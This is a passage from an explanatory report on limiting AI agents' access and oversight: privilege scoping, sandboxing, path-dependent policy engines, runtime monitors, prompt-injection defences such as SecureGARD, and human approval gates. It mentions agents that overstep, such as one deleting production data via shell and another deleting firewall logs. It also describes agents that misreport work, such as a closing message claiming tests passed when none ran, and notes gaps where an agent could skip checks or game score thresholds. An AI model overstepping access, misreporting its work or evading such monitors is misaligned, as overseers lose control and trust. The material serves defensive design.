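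Labelling tools by privilege can improve an agent's choice of tools. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, repeated the test on eight models and added a note to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". The notes reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, but on most models they mainly delayed it until the weaker tools had failed once. With both the notes and the instruction, the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1% in the best case. These tests are simulations designed to encourage the use of more powerful tools than a task needs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used such tools unnecessarily in the original test. Newer models may do better still, but an operator would still be relying on the model to choose the right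 tool.

A short tool list constrains an agent unless one of the tools is a shell or a code interpreter. A tool that reads one table can do only that, but a shell accepts an entire program as input. The PocketOS agent didn't need a deletion tool because it could send the request from the command line. Abdelwahab writes that an agent cannot go rogue through Railway's MCP server because the server offers only predefined tools, but this doesn't restrict an agent that bypasses the server. Once an agent can run code, it is limited by the files, credentials and network connections that the code can use.

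### Setting the limits in order

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends most of the controls below. It supports its recommendations with hypothetical scenarios, not measurements.

1. List the systems the task needs and what the agent must do in each. The operator can connect a system, supply an extract from it, or leave it out. An extract is safer, but the agent can use only what somebody thought to include. If staff keep adding access during runs, the list is too short, and permissions that go unused for several quarters suggest it is too long. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that excludes a report based on unpublished revenue.

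2. Give the agent its own identity. The alternatives are an employee's account, which mixes the agent's actions with the employee's in every log, or an account that several agents share. A separate identity costs administrative work, since somebody has to register it, assign it an owner and retire it. An agent that is running but missing from the register is a clear sign of failure. Identity alone does not prevent a "confused deputy", a trusted program that acts for somebody with fewer rights. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an insider outside the privileged IT group asks a patching agent to clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes them. Checking the requester's rights as well as the agent's would prevent this. Standards for agent identity are still in development. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*,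 published a draft concept paper for the US standards institute NIST, and Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) reports that it drew over 600 formal responses.

3. Issue narrow, short-lived credentials. A credential can be narrow in the data it covers, the operations it allows, the environment it works in and the time before it expires. One that lasts an hour each quarter is usable for four hours a year, compared with 8,760 for a permanent one. Expiry does little about damage during the run itself, and it may interrupt a slow run halfway. The authorization survey therefore wants such controls judged on false denials, delay and the burden on users as well as on the attacks they prevent. A direct test is to try a forbidden operation on dummy data. If a domain token can delete a test volume, the restriction has failed. Systems should also check permissions at every request,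 because a decision stored at start-up may outlast the permission behind it.

4. Separate reading from writing. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mozi*, do this in an agent system for drug discovery. It sorts tools into reading, computing and writing, and its code removes tools that a worker's role does not allow. It also has a permissive mode for debugging that exposes everything, and finding that mode switched on in production would be a plain failure. Separation means that an agent that discovers an error cannot correct it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed a case in August that shows the risk on the other side: an AI assistant booking a gym class removed another customer from the waiting list and could not reverse it. With read access only, it could have found the class and left the booking to its user.

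5. Isolate the place where the agent's code runs. A container is cheap to start but shares the core of the host's operating system, while a virtual machine has its own and separates the two more strongly. Either should hold only the files for the task, with no credentials for other work and no ability to alter the logs. Somebody has to copy data in and results out, and the agent loses software that it would have found on an ordinary machine. The operator can place a fake credential outside the boundary and raise an alert if anything tries to use it. Calling an environment "staging" does not isolate it, as PocketOS discovered.

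6. Restrict network access. The usual choices are no connection, a list of approved addresses, or the open internet. An approved list interferes with research, because nobody knows in advance which site has the competitor's results. It also stops short of controlling what the agent sends to an approved site, and a site that accepts uploads can receive confidential data. A successful connection from the sandbox to an unlisted address means the restriction has failed. MCP servers need the same test separately, since they may run outside the sandbox.

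7. Cap steps, time and spending. With the same prices, caching and step size as in the earlier 200-step example, input costs about $0.95 for 40 steps and $38 for 400. The ten-step limit common in the survey Stein cites would leave the report agent little room for an unexpected query. A cap must cover sub-agents as well. If each agent may take 40 steps and start three others, two levels of delegation produce 13 agents and 520 steps. It should also count the steps an agent actually takes. The outline of *Mozi* sets a step budget for the initial plan but shows no further check when the system revises the plan. If many runs end at the cap, it is too low or the agent is going in circles. Either way, the program should report an unfinished task instead of sending a partial result.

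Caps can also apply to consequences. A limit of one email per run or 5,000 database rows would contain a leak better than a limit on steps, because an agent can export a whole table in one step.

### The quarterly-report agent before and after

Suppose a finance manager first ran the quarterly-report agent from an ordinary work account. The table shows a possible result of narrowing the agent's access, with illustrative numbers.

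| Access | Before | After | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The manager's account | Its own account, with credentials that last one hour | Access to the manager's other systems |
| Customer database | Read and change everything | Read account number, region, contract value and status | Customer names |
| Financial records | Read and change all years | Read revenue, costs and refunds for five quarters | Longer trends |
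| Web | Any address | A search tool and ten approved sites | Other sources |
| Scripts | Run on the manager's laptop | Run in a sandbox with no network | Downloading extra software |
| Shared folder | Change any file | Add files to one folder | Correcting old reports |
| Email | Any recipient and text | Send the saved report once, to a list the manager keeps | Replies and new recipients |
| Budget | No cap | 40 steps, 30 minutes and $5 | Unusually long investigations |

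The agent can still investigate low revenue, because the manager included refunds. It can no longer take the recipients from last quarter's notes, so the manager has to decide whether the outside accountant belongs on the list. It also cannot name the largest customer that left. Someone with access to the names could add that one to the report by hand, which takes a few minutes each quarter and keeps every other name out of the agent's context.

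### What permissions cannot do

The narrowed agent is allowed to read unpublished revenue and search the web. If it includes the company's revenue in a query to find competitors with similar revenue, the search provider receives that figure. A search looks like reading, even though the query sends text outside the company. A filter could block the exact number, but the agent might round it or describe it in words.

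The manager could remove web access but would lose the comparison with competitors. Alternatively, one agent could search the web without access to internal records and pass its findings to a second agent that has the records but no web access. Revenue figures then cannot reach the search provider as long as nothing flows back to the first agent, but the second agent cannot request a follow-up search when the figures raise a new question. The first agent's findings may also contain misleading text from a web page.

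Several agents with modest permissions can create the same problem between them. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) treats this as something to check at design time, by examining how the permissions of different agents in a company might combine. This can identify arrangements that need an approval gate, further checks during the run, or a redesign. Twenty tools form only 190 pairs, which a reviewer could go through in a day or two. But many pairs are harmless with one set of data and harmful with another, and forbidding every doubtful pair would leave the agent unable to write the report. To keep both permissions and refuse the search only after the agent has read the revenue figures, a rule would have to take the agent's earlier actions into account.

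## Writing rules that depend on earlier actions

The report agent from the previous section needs a rule that it may not search the web once it has read unpublished revenue. This rule is path-dependent, meaning that whether a search is allowed depends on what the agent did earlier. Enforcing it takes very little memory, because a checking program outside the agent needs only two states. The program starts in "no revenue read", switches to "revenue read" when the agent first queries unpublished revenue, and refuses every search from then on. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) presents the same two-state machine for a rule that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file.

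Under this rule the agent keeps both permissions. It can look up the competitor's results and then read the company's figures, but it can't search again after that. Checking during the run also avoids part of the prediction problem, because each check only has to determine whether one proposed action is allowed, given the history so far.

### The policy function

Kaptein and colleagues turn such rules into a general framework. They record a run as a path P = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ), in which each step has a type, an input and an output. A step is a call to a language model, a call to a tool, or a delegation to another agent that then produces a path of its own. Before each action, a program they call the policy engine applies every rule in force. Each rule j is a function:

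π_j(A, P_i, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity and registered details, such as its owner and purpose. P_i is the path up to step i. The proposed action s* has a type and an input but no output yet, because the agent hasn't carried it out. Σ is a record that all the organisation's agents share, which could show, for example, which agents have read which kinds of data. The result is meant to be the probability that the action would violate rule j.

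The same inputs must always give the same score, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision. A language model may help judge an action, but the call to the model becomes a step in the path, and the rule uses the recorded answer.

Ordinary permissions are a special case of this format. A permission rule returns 0 if the agent may take that type of action and 1 if it may not, so it needs only A and the type of s*. A rule that checks email recipients against a fixed list also needs the input of s*. Neither rule uses P_i or Σ, so each gives the same result whether the agent sends an email before or after reading sensitive data.

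A prompt instruction doesn't fit the format, because nothing evaluates it when the model proposes an action. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) measured how much this matters. It gave agents projects made of linked steps, with requests arriving out of order and some steps already finished or cancelled. Given only the conversation, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters got 38% of the projects entirely right. An exact checklist at every turn raised this to 55%, though in one run the model noted that a step was already done and then did it again. A specific instruction about the current request raised the score to 84%, and a gate that refused any action conflicting with the project's state raised it to 98%.

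These results are for the model without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning switched on, the instruction and the gate no longer differed significantly. The 98% is also weak evidence about the model, since a trivial program that attempts every requested step would score 99% behind the same gate.

### Scoring the report email twice

To combine the rules, the policy engine calculates the probability that the action violates at least one of them:

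v = 1 − Π(1 − π_j)

Two example rules from Kaptein and colleagues apply to the report agent's email. One scores an external send by dividing the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read by the top of the sensitivity scale. The other divides the number of steps the agent has taken by a maximum. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 4 and the manager has raised the agent's limit to 100 steps.

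If the agent proposes the email at step 1, before reading anything sensitive, the scores are 0/4 = 0 and 1/100 = 0.01. The combined score is 1 − (1 × 0.99) = 0.01. If it proposes the same email at step 40, after reading data of sensitivity 3, the scores are 3/4 = 0.75 and 40/100 = 0.40. The combined score is 1 − (0.25 × 0.60) = 0.85, whereas a permission check would give 0 in both cases.

The organisation sets thresholds on the score that determine whether the engine lets the action through, pauses it (for instance to ask a person for approval), or blocks it and ends the task. With a blocking threshold of 0.8, the engine lets the first email through and blocks the second.

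The 0.85 isn't a measured probability, however. If it were calibrated, about 85 of every 100 such emails would violate a rule. Checking that requires a large collection of past runs with the real violations marked, and Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that no large enough collection exists yet. The score also depends on arbitrary choices. If the company adds a fifth level to the top of its sensitivity scale, the same email scores 0.60 on the first rule and 0.76 overall, which is below the threshold. An email sent at step 85 by an agent that has read nothing sensitive also scores 0.85.

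Multiplying the scores assumes that violations of different rules are independent. The true probability would be 0.75 if every action that violated the step rule also violated the data rule, and 1 if the two kinds of violation overlapped as little as possible. Many low scores can also produce a high combined score. Ten rules that each score 0.10 give a combined 0.65, so together they may stop an action that none of them would stop alone. Kaptein and colleagues introduce the formula as one that doesn't grow artificially with the number of rules, but later list this growth as an open problem.

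These problems affect only graded scores. If every rule scores either 0 or 1, the formula gives 1 when the action violates any rule and 0 otherwise, with no assumption about independence. Kaptein and colleagues expect most rules in practice to score this way. For the report agent, the manager could refuse external emails after a level-3 read and use the graded scores to choose which runs to review.

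The framework also sets a limit for all agents together. The organisation tries to maximise the total value of completed tasks while keeping the expected sum of their final scores at or below a risk budget B:

maximise E[Σu] subject to E[Σv_T] ≤ B

Here u is the value of a task and v_T is the combined score at its last step. Without u in the formula, the best policy engine would block everything. A budget of 0.1 means the organisation accepts an expected 0.1 rule-breaking tasks at any moment. But a harmless ten-step run of the report agent would use up this whole budget, because its step count alone gives it a score of 0.10.

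Measuring only the last step can also give a task the wrong score. If the agent sends the email at step 40 and writes a log entry at step 41, the data rule scores the log entry 0, and the task counts as 0.41 instead of 0.85. If the engine blocks the email, the task still counts as 0.85 even though nothing left the company. Taking the highest score among the steps that actually ran would correct both errors.

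### Replacing the history with a few values

The policy engine can keep a few running values for each task and update them as the agent works, instead of rereading the whole path at every step. For the email at step 40, the two rules use only the numbers 3 and 40. Each update takes no more work at step 4,000 than at step 4. A context summary may drop something important, but an engineer can choose these values to preserve exactly what the rules use.

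| Aim of the rule | Value the engine keeps | Verdict on the next action |
|---|---|---|
| Keep sensitive data inside | Highest sensitivity read so far | An external send scores this value ÷ 4 |
| Limit long runs | Number of steps | Every action scores this number ÷ 100 |
| Check for personal data first | Whether a check has run | Access to personal data scores 1 if not |
| Keep two kinds of data apart | Which kinds each agent has accessed | Access to the other kind scores 1 |

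Such values are coarse. The highest sensitivity never falls, so after one level-3 read, even an email saying that the report will be late scores 0.75. The personal-data rule accepts any earlier check, even one of a different table. An engineer can make the rules more precise by keeping more values, such as whether each table has been checked.

The values also depend on correct labels. If someone has labelled the customer table as 1 instead of 3, the email at step 40 scores only 0.55. Free-text fields are especially hard to label, because a salesperson can type anything into a notes column.

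Running values can also reveal harm that builds up gradually. Stewart's *Ethical Non-Closure Under Agentification* describes a three-stage hiring process with a rule that a protected group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the majority's. Each stage just meets the standard, but the ratios multiply, so the group's selection rate over the whole process is only about 51% of the majority's. Checking the running product of the ratios would reveal the shortfall after the second stage, when the product is 64%. Stewart's argument is conceptual, but the arithmetic holds for any process in which each stage selects from the people who passed the last.

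Some rules need information that no single agent's history contains. The bank with separate advisory and trading agents, described earlier, needs an information-barrier rule. The rule scores 1 if an agent proposes an action involving one side of the barrier and the shared record Σ shows that the agent holds data from the other side. Suppose the advisory agent reads about a pending takeover and passes a short note to the trading agent, which then proposes to buy shares. The trading agent's history contains only a harmless-looking note and a proposed purchase, and the advisory agent's history contains no purchase. The engine can connect the two histories only if the note keeps its takeover label in the shared record.

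Kaptein and colleagues consider it an open question what should carry over when one agent delegates to another, beyond the highest sensitivity and any barrier labels. Timing is also a problem, because the engine will allow the purchase if it checks before the shared record includes the takeover label. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing a policy engine of this kind, and they concede in their paper that the shared record may miss violations when many agents act at once. Making every agent wait for an up-to-date record would prevent this but slow the agents down.

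### Checking before and after an action

A check before the action can stop the email from being sent. If the logs are only checked afterwards, the check can detect the violation and perhaps prevent the next one, but the accountant already has the customer names. In the PocketOS case, even an instant alert would have come too late. Checking afterwards is less of a problem for actions that are easy to reverse, such as saving a draft. It may also be the only option if an outside supplier runs the agent and gives its customers only logs.

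Checking actions beforehand makes the agents depend on the policy engine. If the engine fails, the organisation must either stop the agents or let them run unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues advise stopping them wherever regulation requires guarantees. They also suggest running each new rule in a logging-only mode first, to see what it would have blocked.

Prevention works only if no action can bypass the check. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish enforced compliance from voluntary compliance, in which the agent calls the engine and could skip the call. They say agents call Kyvvu's engine before each step, but that doesn't show that an agent can't skip the call. An operator can reduce this risk by placing the check in the service that holds the email credentials, so that no email can leave without passing the check.

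Code that the agent writes is harder to cover. The engine treats a script as one step, even if the script reads a table, compresses it and uploads the result. Either the sandbox must submit each operation inside the script for checking, or the script must run without network access, as it does for the narrowed report agent. Kaptein and colleagues describe complete checking as an unproved assumption about the agent's environment. They also assume that agents do not plan around the rules, and call this assumption fragile. An agent with long-term memory and access to its own scores might learn to keep every step below the threshold and still reach a forbidden result.

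### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

Even a perfect checkpoint has limits. Schneider proved that a monitor that watches a program run, and can only halt it, enforces safety properties and no others. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. More precisely, every run that violates it has a point after which no continuation could put things right:

if run σ violates the rule, then for some i, σ[..i]τ violates it for every continuation τ

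Here σ[..i] is the first i steps of the run. "No web search after reading revenue" is a safety property, because nothing the agent does later can undo the search. Basin et al. (2012) note that access rules based on history are also safety properties.

A monitor that works by halting the agent can stop a bad email but cannot make the agent write a good report. It therefore cannot enforce a rule such as "the report eventually reaches the board", which is not a safety property. At every point the agent might still send the report, so there is never a reason to halt it, and halting would only ensure that the report never arrives.

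The monitor cannot exactly enforce the rule "The email reveals nothing about revenue" either, but for a different reason. Whether a sentence reveals a figure depends partly on what the agent would have written if the figure had been different, and the monitor has only the run that took place. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as no external email after the agent reads the revenue figures, but it will then also block harmless emails.

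Monitors also cannot enforce some safety properties. A monitor can enforce a limit of 100 steps by halting the agent, but it cannot ensure that the agent delivers a result within 30 minutes, because time keeps passing after the agent halts. Schneider also requires that the program be unable to alter the monitor, and that the rule's definition of "send" include every way of sending. For the report agent, that includes web searches and scripts as well as the email tool.

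*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proved that a monitor can enforce more policies if it can suppress or insert actions as well as halt the agent. Suppose that every batch of files the report agent publishes must end with a check of the totals. Halfway through a batch, the agent is violating this rule, but a later check would fix that. A monitor that can only halt the agent would have to stop good batches early or let incomplete ones through. A stronger monitor can report each file to the agent as published while holding it in a hidden folder, then release the batch once the totals check succeeds. Databases use the same method for transactions.

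This works only for actions that the monitor can convincingly fake. It cannot fake sending an email if the agent needs the reply, or searching the web if the agent needs the results. Delaying an action can also change its effect, as with an email about a meeting that starts in ten minutes.

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) sets out two requirements for good enforcement. A monitor is sound if everything it outputs obeys the rule, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of runs that already obeyed the rule. A monitor that blocks everything is sound but useless, so a test should measure both the violations a monitor prevents and the legitimate work it allows.

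### AgentSpec and rules for named tools

Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, but other researchers have tested rules that act before an agent does. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language in which each rule has a trigger, conditions to check and a response. A rule for the report agent's email could look like this:

```
rule @email_after_sensitive_read
trigger send_email
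check
    has_read_sensitive_data
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

A compliance officer can read this without knowing how to program, but somebody still has to write the function that implements `has_read_sensitive_data`. The function can use the agent's history. Besides asking the user to inspect the action, a rule can stop the agent, carry out a fixed action or have the model reconsider.

Wang and colleagues first gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, with one rule per category. They report that the rules caught over 90% of unsafe code, but their results list 422 attempts to run code, of which the rules flagged 333, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent had ignored the instruction and written code without the requested flaw. After inspecting the flagged programs, they let 58 through as harmless. Because they had written the rules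 from descriptions of the same risks, the test doesn't show how well such rules handle risks that nobody has described.

For a simulated household robot, the rules reduced hazardous actions to zero in all ten categories, while completion of safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios, the vehicle obeyed the law every time. Speed isn't a serious objection, because checking the conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while runs took about 10 to 25 seconds. However, most of the example rules that Wang and colleagues describe check the current action, such as what the robot is about to pour water on. The results are therefore better evidence that such rules can stop an action than that people can write good rules that depend on earlier actions.

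Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, write the rules. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the robot, they report 95.6% precision and 71.0% recall, so the rules were usually right when they triggered but missed 29% of the unsafe cases. Elsewhere they say the rules stopped 95.6% of risky cases, which conflicts with the reported recall.

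One rule protected only the sensitive files named in the examples, and another banned all pouring, even onto a houseplant. A third, about misplacing a lit candle, did not check whether the robot was holding one. Newer models would probably write better rules, but a person could find all three errors by testing the rules on cases outside the examples.

### SecureGARD and rules for kinds of action

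A rule triggered by `send_email` doesn't cover a second messaging tool that a server adds during the run. *SecureGARD* (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by translating every tool call into a general type of action and attaching the rules to the types. The system records which facts each type of action requires, changes or can confirm, and keeps a list of verified facts about the current run. It marks an action as forbidden if it goes beyond what the user's request authorises, waiting if a required fact is missing, and ready otherwise. The system would still apply the wrong rule if it translated a call into the wrong type.

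In one example, a user asks the agent to send a payroll file to Dora. A malicious email gives a false address for Dora and claims it is already verified. SecureGARD doesn't accept an email's claim as a verified fact, so the agent can't send the file yet. After the agent looks Dora up in the contacts and finds a different address, the system forbids sending the file to the address in the email.

Xiong and colleagues tested this on three benchmarks of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads. The table compares agents that have no defence with agents under SecureGARD.

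| Model | Benchmark | Successful attacks: no defence | Successful attacks: SecureGARD | Tasks completed without an attack: no defence | Tasks completed without an attack: SecureGARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | AgentDojo | 27.3% | 0% | 67.4% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | ASB | 49.1% | 0% | 51.7% | 34.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | AgentDyn | 50.0% | 0% | 46.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | AgentDojo | 2.8% | 0% | 87.3% | 61.4% |
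| Qwen3.8-Flash | ASB | 10.5% | 0% | 23.7% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | AgentDyn | 2.2% | 0% | 73.3% | 26.7% |

No attack succeeded, but the agents often completed far fewer tasks. On AgentDyn, which has unfamiliar tools and changing environments, the defence cut the attack success rate for Qwen3.8-Flash from 2.2% to zero, but it also cut the number of completed tasks by almost two thirds. Other defences did worse there. One of them, CaMeL, stopped every attack but completed no tasks, so it is sound but not transparent in the sense that Ligatti and colleagues defined.

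The path-dependent rules also contribute less to security than the zeros suggest. Xiong and colleagues traced 477 attacked runs of GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo. A separate step that cleans incoming content changed something in 421 of them, and the agent proposed an action in line with the attack in only 38. The rules rejected or postponed such actions in 13 runs. The agent carried one out in 26 runs, but none achieved the attacker's goal.

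When the researchers removed the checks against recorded facts, the attack success rate rose from zero to 0.21% (one run in 477), and the agent completed 10.7 percentage points fewer legitimate tasks under attack. Removing the rule that ties every change to the user's request raised the attack success rate to 1.7%. In this test, then, the recorded facts did more to keep the agent useful than to keep it safe. With both protections in place, no attack succeeded in 477 runs, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% at the 95% confidence level, and the benchmark's standard attacks were not designed to defeat SecureGARD.

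Both systems work best when a program can determine from recorded facts whether a condition holds. Zhang and colleagues found the same when they applied their gate to outside benchmarks. On airline customer service, where a written policy determines most answers, the gate raised the large Qwen model's success rate from 39% to 54% but made no difference to a smaller model that rarely broke the policy. On a benchmark where the agent had to recognise from free text when to act, the smaller model did worse with the gate's judgment enforced than with only the conversation. A rule can reliably block an email because the agent has read level-3 data, but it is much less reliable at judging whether a particular sentence reveals the revenue.

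## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

When a rule cannot detect whether an email reveals the revenue, an organisation can have a person decide. An approval gate holds an action until somebody allows or refuses it. Each gate takes up the reviewer's time and delays the agent, so the operator has to decide where gates are worthwhile. The main options are to require approval for every action, only for actions that are irreversible or reach outside the organisation, only for the plan, or only for the result.

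### Four places for a gate

If the manager approves every action, the quarterly-report agent pauses eight times in its eight-step run. The manager sees each action before it takes effect but may learn little about it. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. Approving a routine-looking command such as `python3 setup.py` allows whatever code the script contains. That example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports had both problems).

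If the company required approval for irreversible or external actions, the same run would stop at the email, and also at the web search and the page visit if the company counts them as external. Some products already work this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes OpenAI's Operator, which asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. This option fails when somebody wrongly classifies an action as not needing approval, because the reviewer never sees it.

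Letting users set their own approval rules does not solve this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked to approve each action, another relied on automated review, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. The overreaching actions went ahead 40% of the time with approval of each action, 46% with automated review and 60% with standing rules. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11. Participants in that group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then personally approved most of the overreaching actions that went ahead. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot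 show why this group approved more.

If a person approves only the plan, they make one decision per run, before anything has gone wrong. The manager might see "collect the figures, compare them with a competitor's, write the report, send it". That plan doesn't name the recipients, which the agent will find later in its notes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a later tool call.

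Agents also change their plans. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 real coding sessions. In the 2,646 sessions with both a recoverable plan and a log of actions, agents dropped an average of 27.7% of the planned steps. Developers were no more likely to correct the code later when the agent had departed further from its plan, so the changes may often have been sensible. Even so, the person approved something different from what the agent did.

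Approving only the result also takes one decision per run, and the manager can read the finished report. But by then the accountant already has the email. A manager who relies on the agent's closing message will also miss most of what happened during the run. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that these messages referred to about one action in eleven. When the work differed from the plan, the messages tended to resemble the plan more than the work. In one session, the agent wrote that all tests had passed, although the log recorded no test runs.

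For the report agent, the manager can combine two of these gates by holding the email until someone has read the finished report. That person can then stop the report before it leaves the company.

### The load on reviewers

Suppose a company runs 50 agents, and each makes 40 approval requests an hour for eight hours a day. At 30 seconds each, reviewing the 16,000 daily requests takes about 133 hours, the full working day of 17 reviewers. Each agent also spends at least 20 minutes of every hour waiting for decisions.

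Thirty seconds per decision is a reasonable assumption. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports median decision times of 16 seconds for a bare approval prompt and 39 seconds for one with a full log of earlier actions. At those speeds, the company would need about 9 reviewers for bare prompts or 21 for prompts with the full log.

Two sets of figures suggest how much selective gates could reduce this load. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agents, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval, while 720 went beyond it (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, 2026). Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classed only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls as irreversible. The table applies these rates to the 16,000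 requests. Its figures for plans and results assume that each agent completes one run an hour and that a reviewer spends three minutes on a plan and ten on a result.

| What a person approves | Decisions per day | Time per decision | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 16,000 | 30 seconds | 133 hours |
| Actions outside the sandbox | 1,152 | 30 seconds | 9.6 hours |
| Irreversible actions | 128 | 30 seconds | 1.1 hours |
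| Every plan | 400 | 3 minutes | 20 hours |
| Every result | 400 | 10 minutes | 67 hours |

With 128 decisions a day, one reviewer could spend almost four minutes on each. But both rates come from data in which coding is common, and agents that send email all day would need many more approvals. An escalation rule based on past records, like the one described earlier, could narrow the list further.

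Another option is to have a second model check requests first. In OpenAI's snapshot, the second model denied 7 of the 720 requests. The coding agent then found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. At that rate, the 50 agents would ask about five questions a day. The second model also caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far, such as by transferring data it shouldn't have. But Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled the model and that it does not see actions inside the sandbox.

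Removing approval gates does not remove all the work of checking. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that the work moves to before the agent acts, when someone has to set the limits of its authority, and to afterwards, when someone has to validate the result and repair unintended effects.

### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the requests are probably harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they object to some decisions, though they may reject a plan over taste.

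The same article gives stronger evidence from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. If 10 of the company's 16,000 daily requests were dangerous, reviewers who refused 13.6% of dangerous requests would approve eight or nine of them.

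Anthropic published these results when it made the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own code. Even so, the detection rate was so low that real users could do much better and still miss most dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

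People's own accounts of how they review requests are more favourable. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a smaller group, in which only 3 of 16 people read prompts carefully and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approval as evidence of what a user wants.

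People also tend to accept an automated system's output when they should check it, which researchers call automation bias. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code passed the checks provided but contained an error. The instructions had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

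Experience with AI agents made no clear difference to the results, but programming skill did. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden errors and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. A visible failure may also have briefly made participants more alert. They caught 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correctly completed task came between the visible failure and the hidden error.

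*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors in the usual lists of agent steps. A redesigned display made people more confident, especially when they were wrong. An organisation therefore has to judge an approval step by the errors its reviewers catch, not by how confident they feel.

### How experienced users supervise agents

Anthropic's February 2026 study gives a more optimistic account of what happens when people stop approving each action. It covers millions of interactions with Claude Code and Anthropic's public API, which other developers use to build agents. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval for all actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40%.

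Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%).

The median turn stayed near 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat as the number of users grew. Because the rise was smooth across model releases, Anthropic suggests that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while success on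 the hardest tasks doubled.

On the public API, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but 67% for complex ones. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving actions to watching and intervening, and that a law requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

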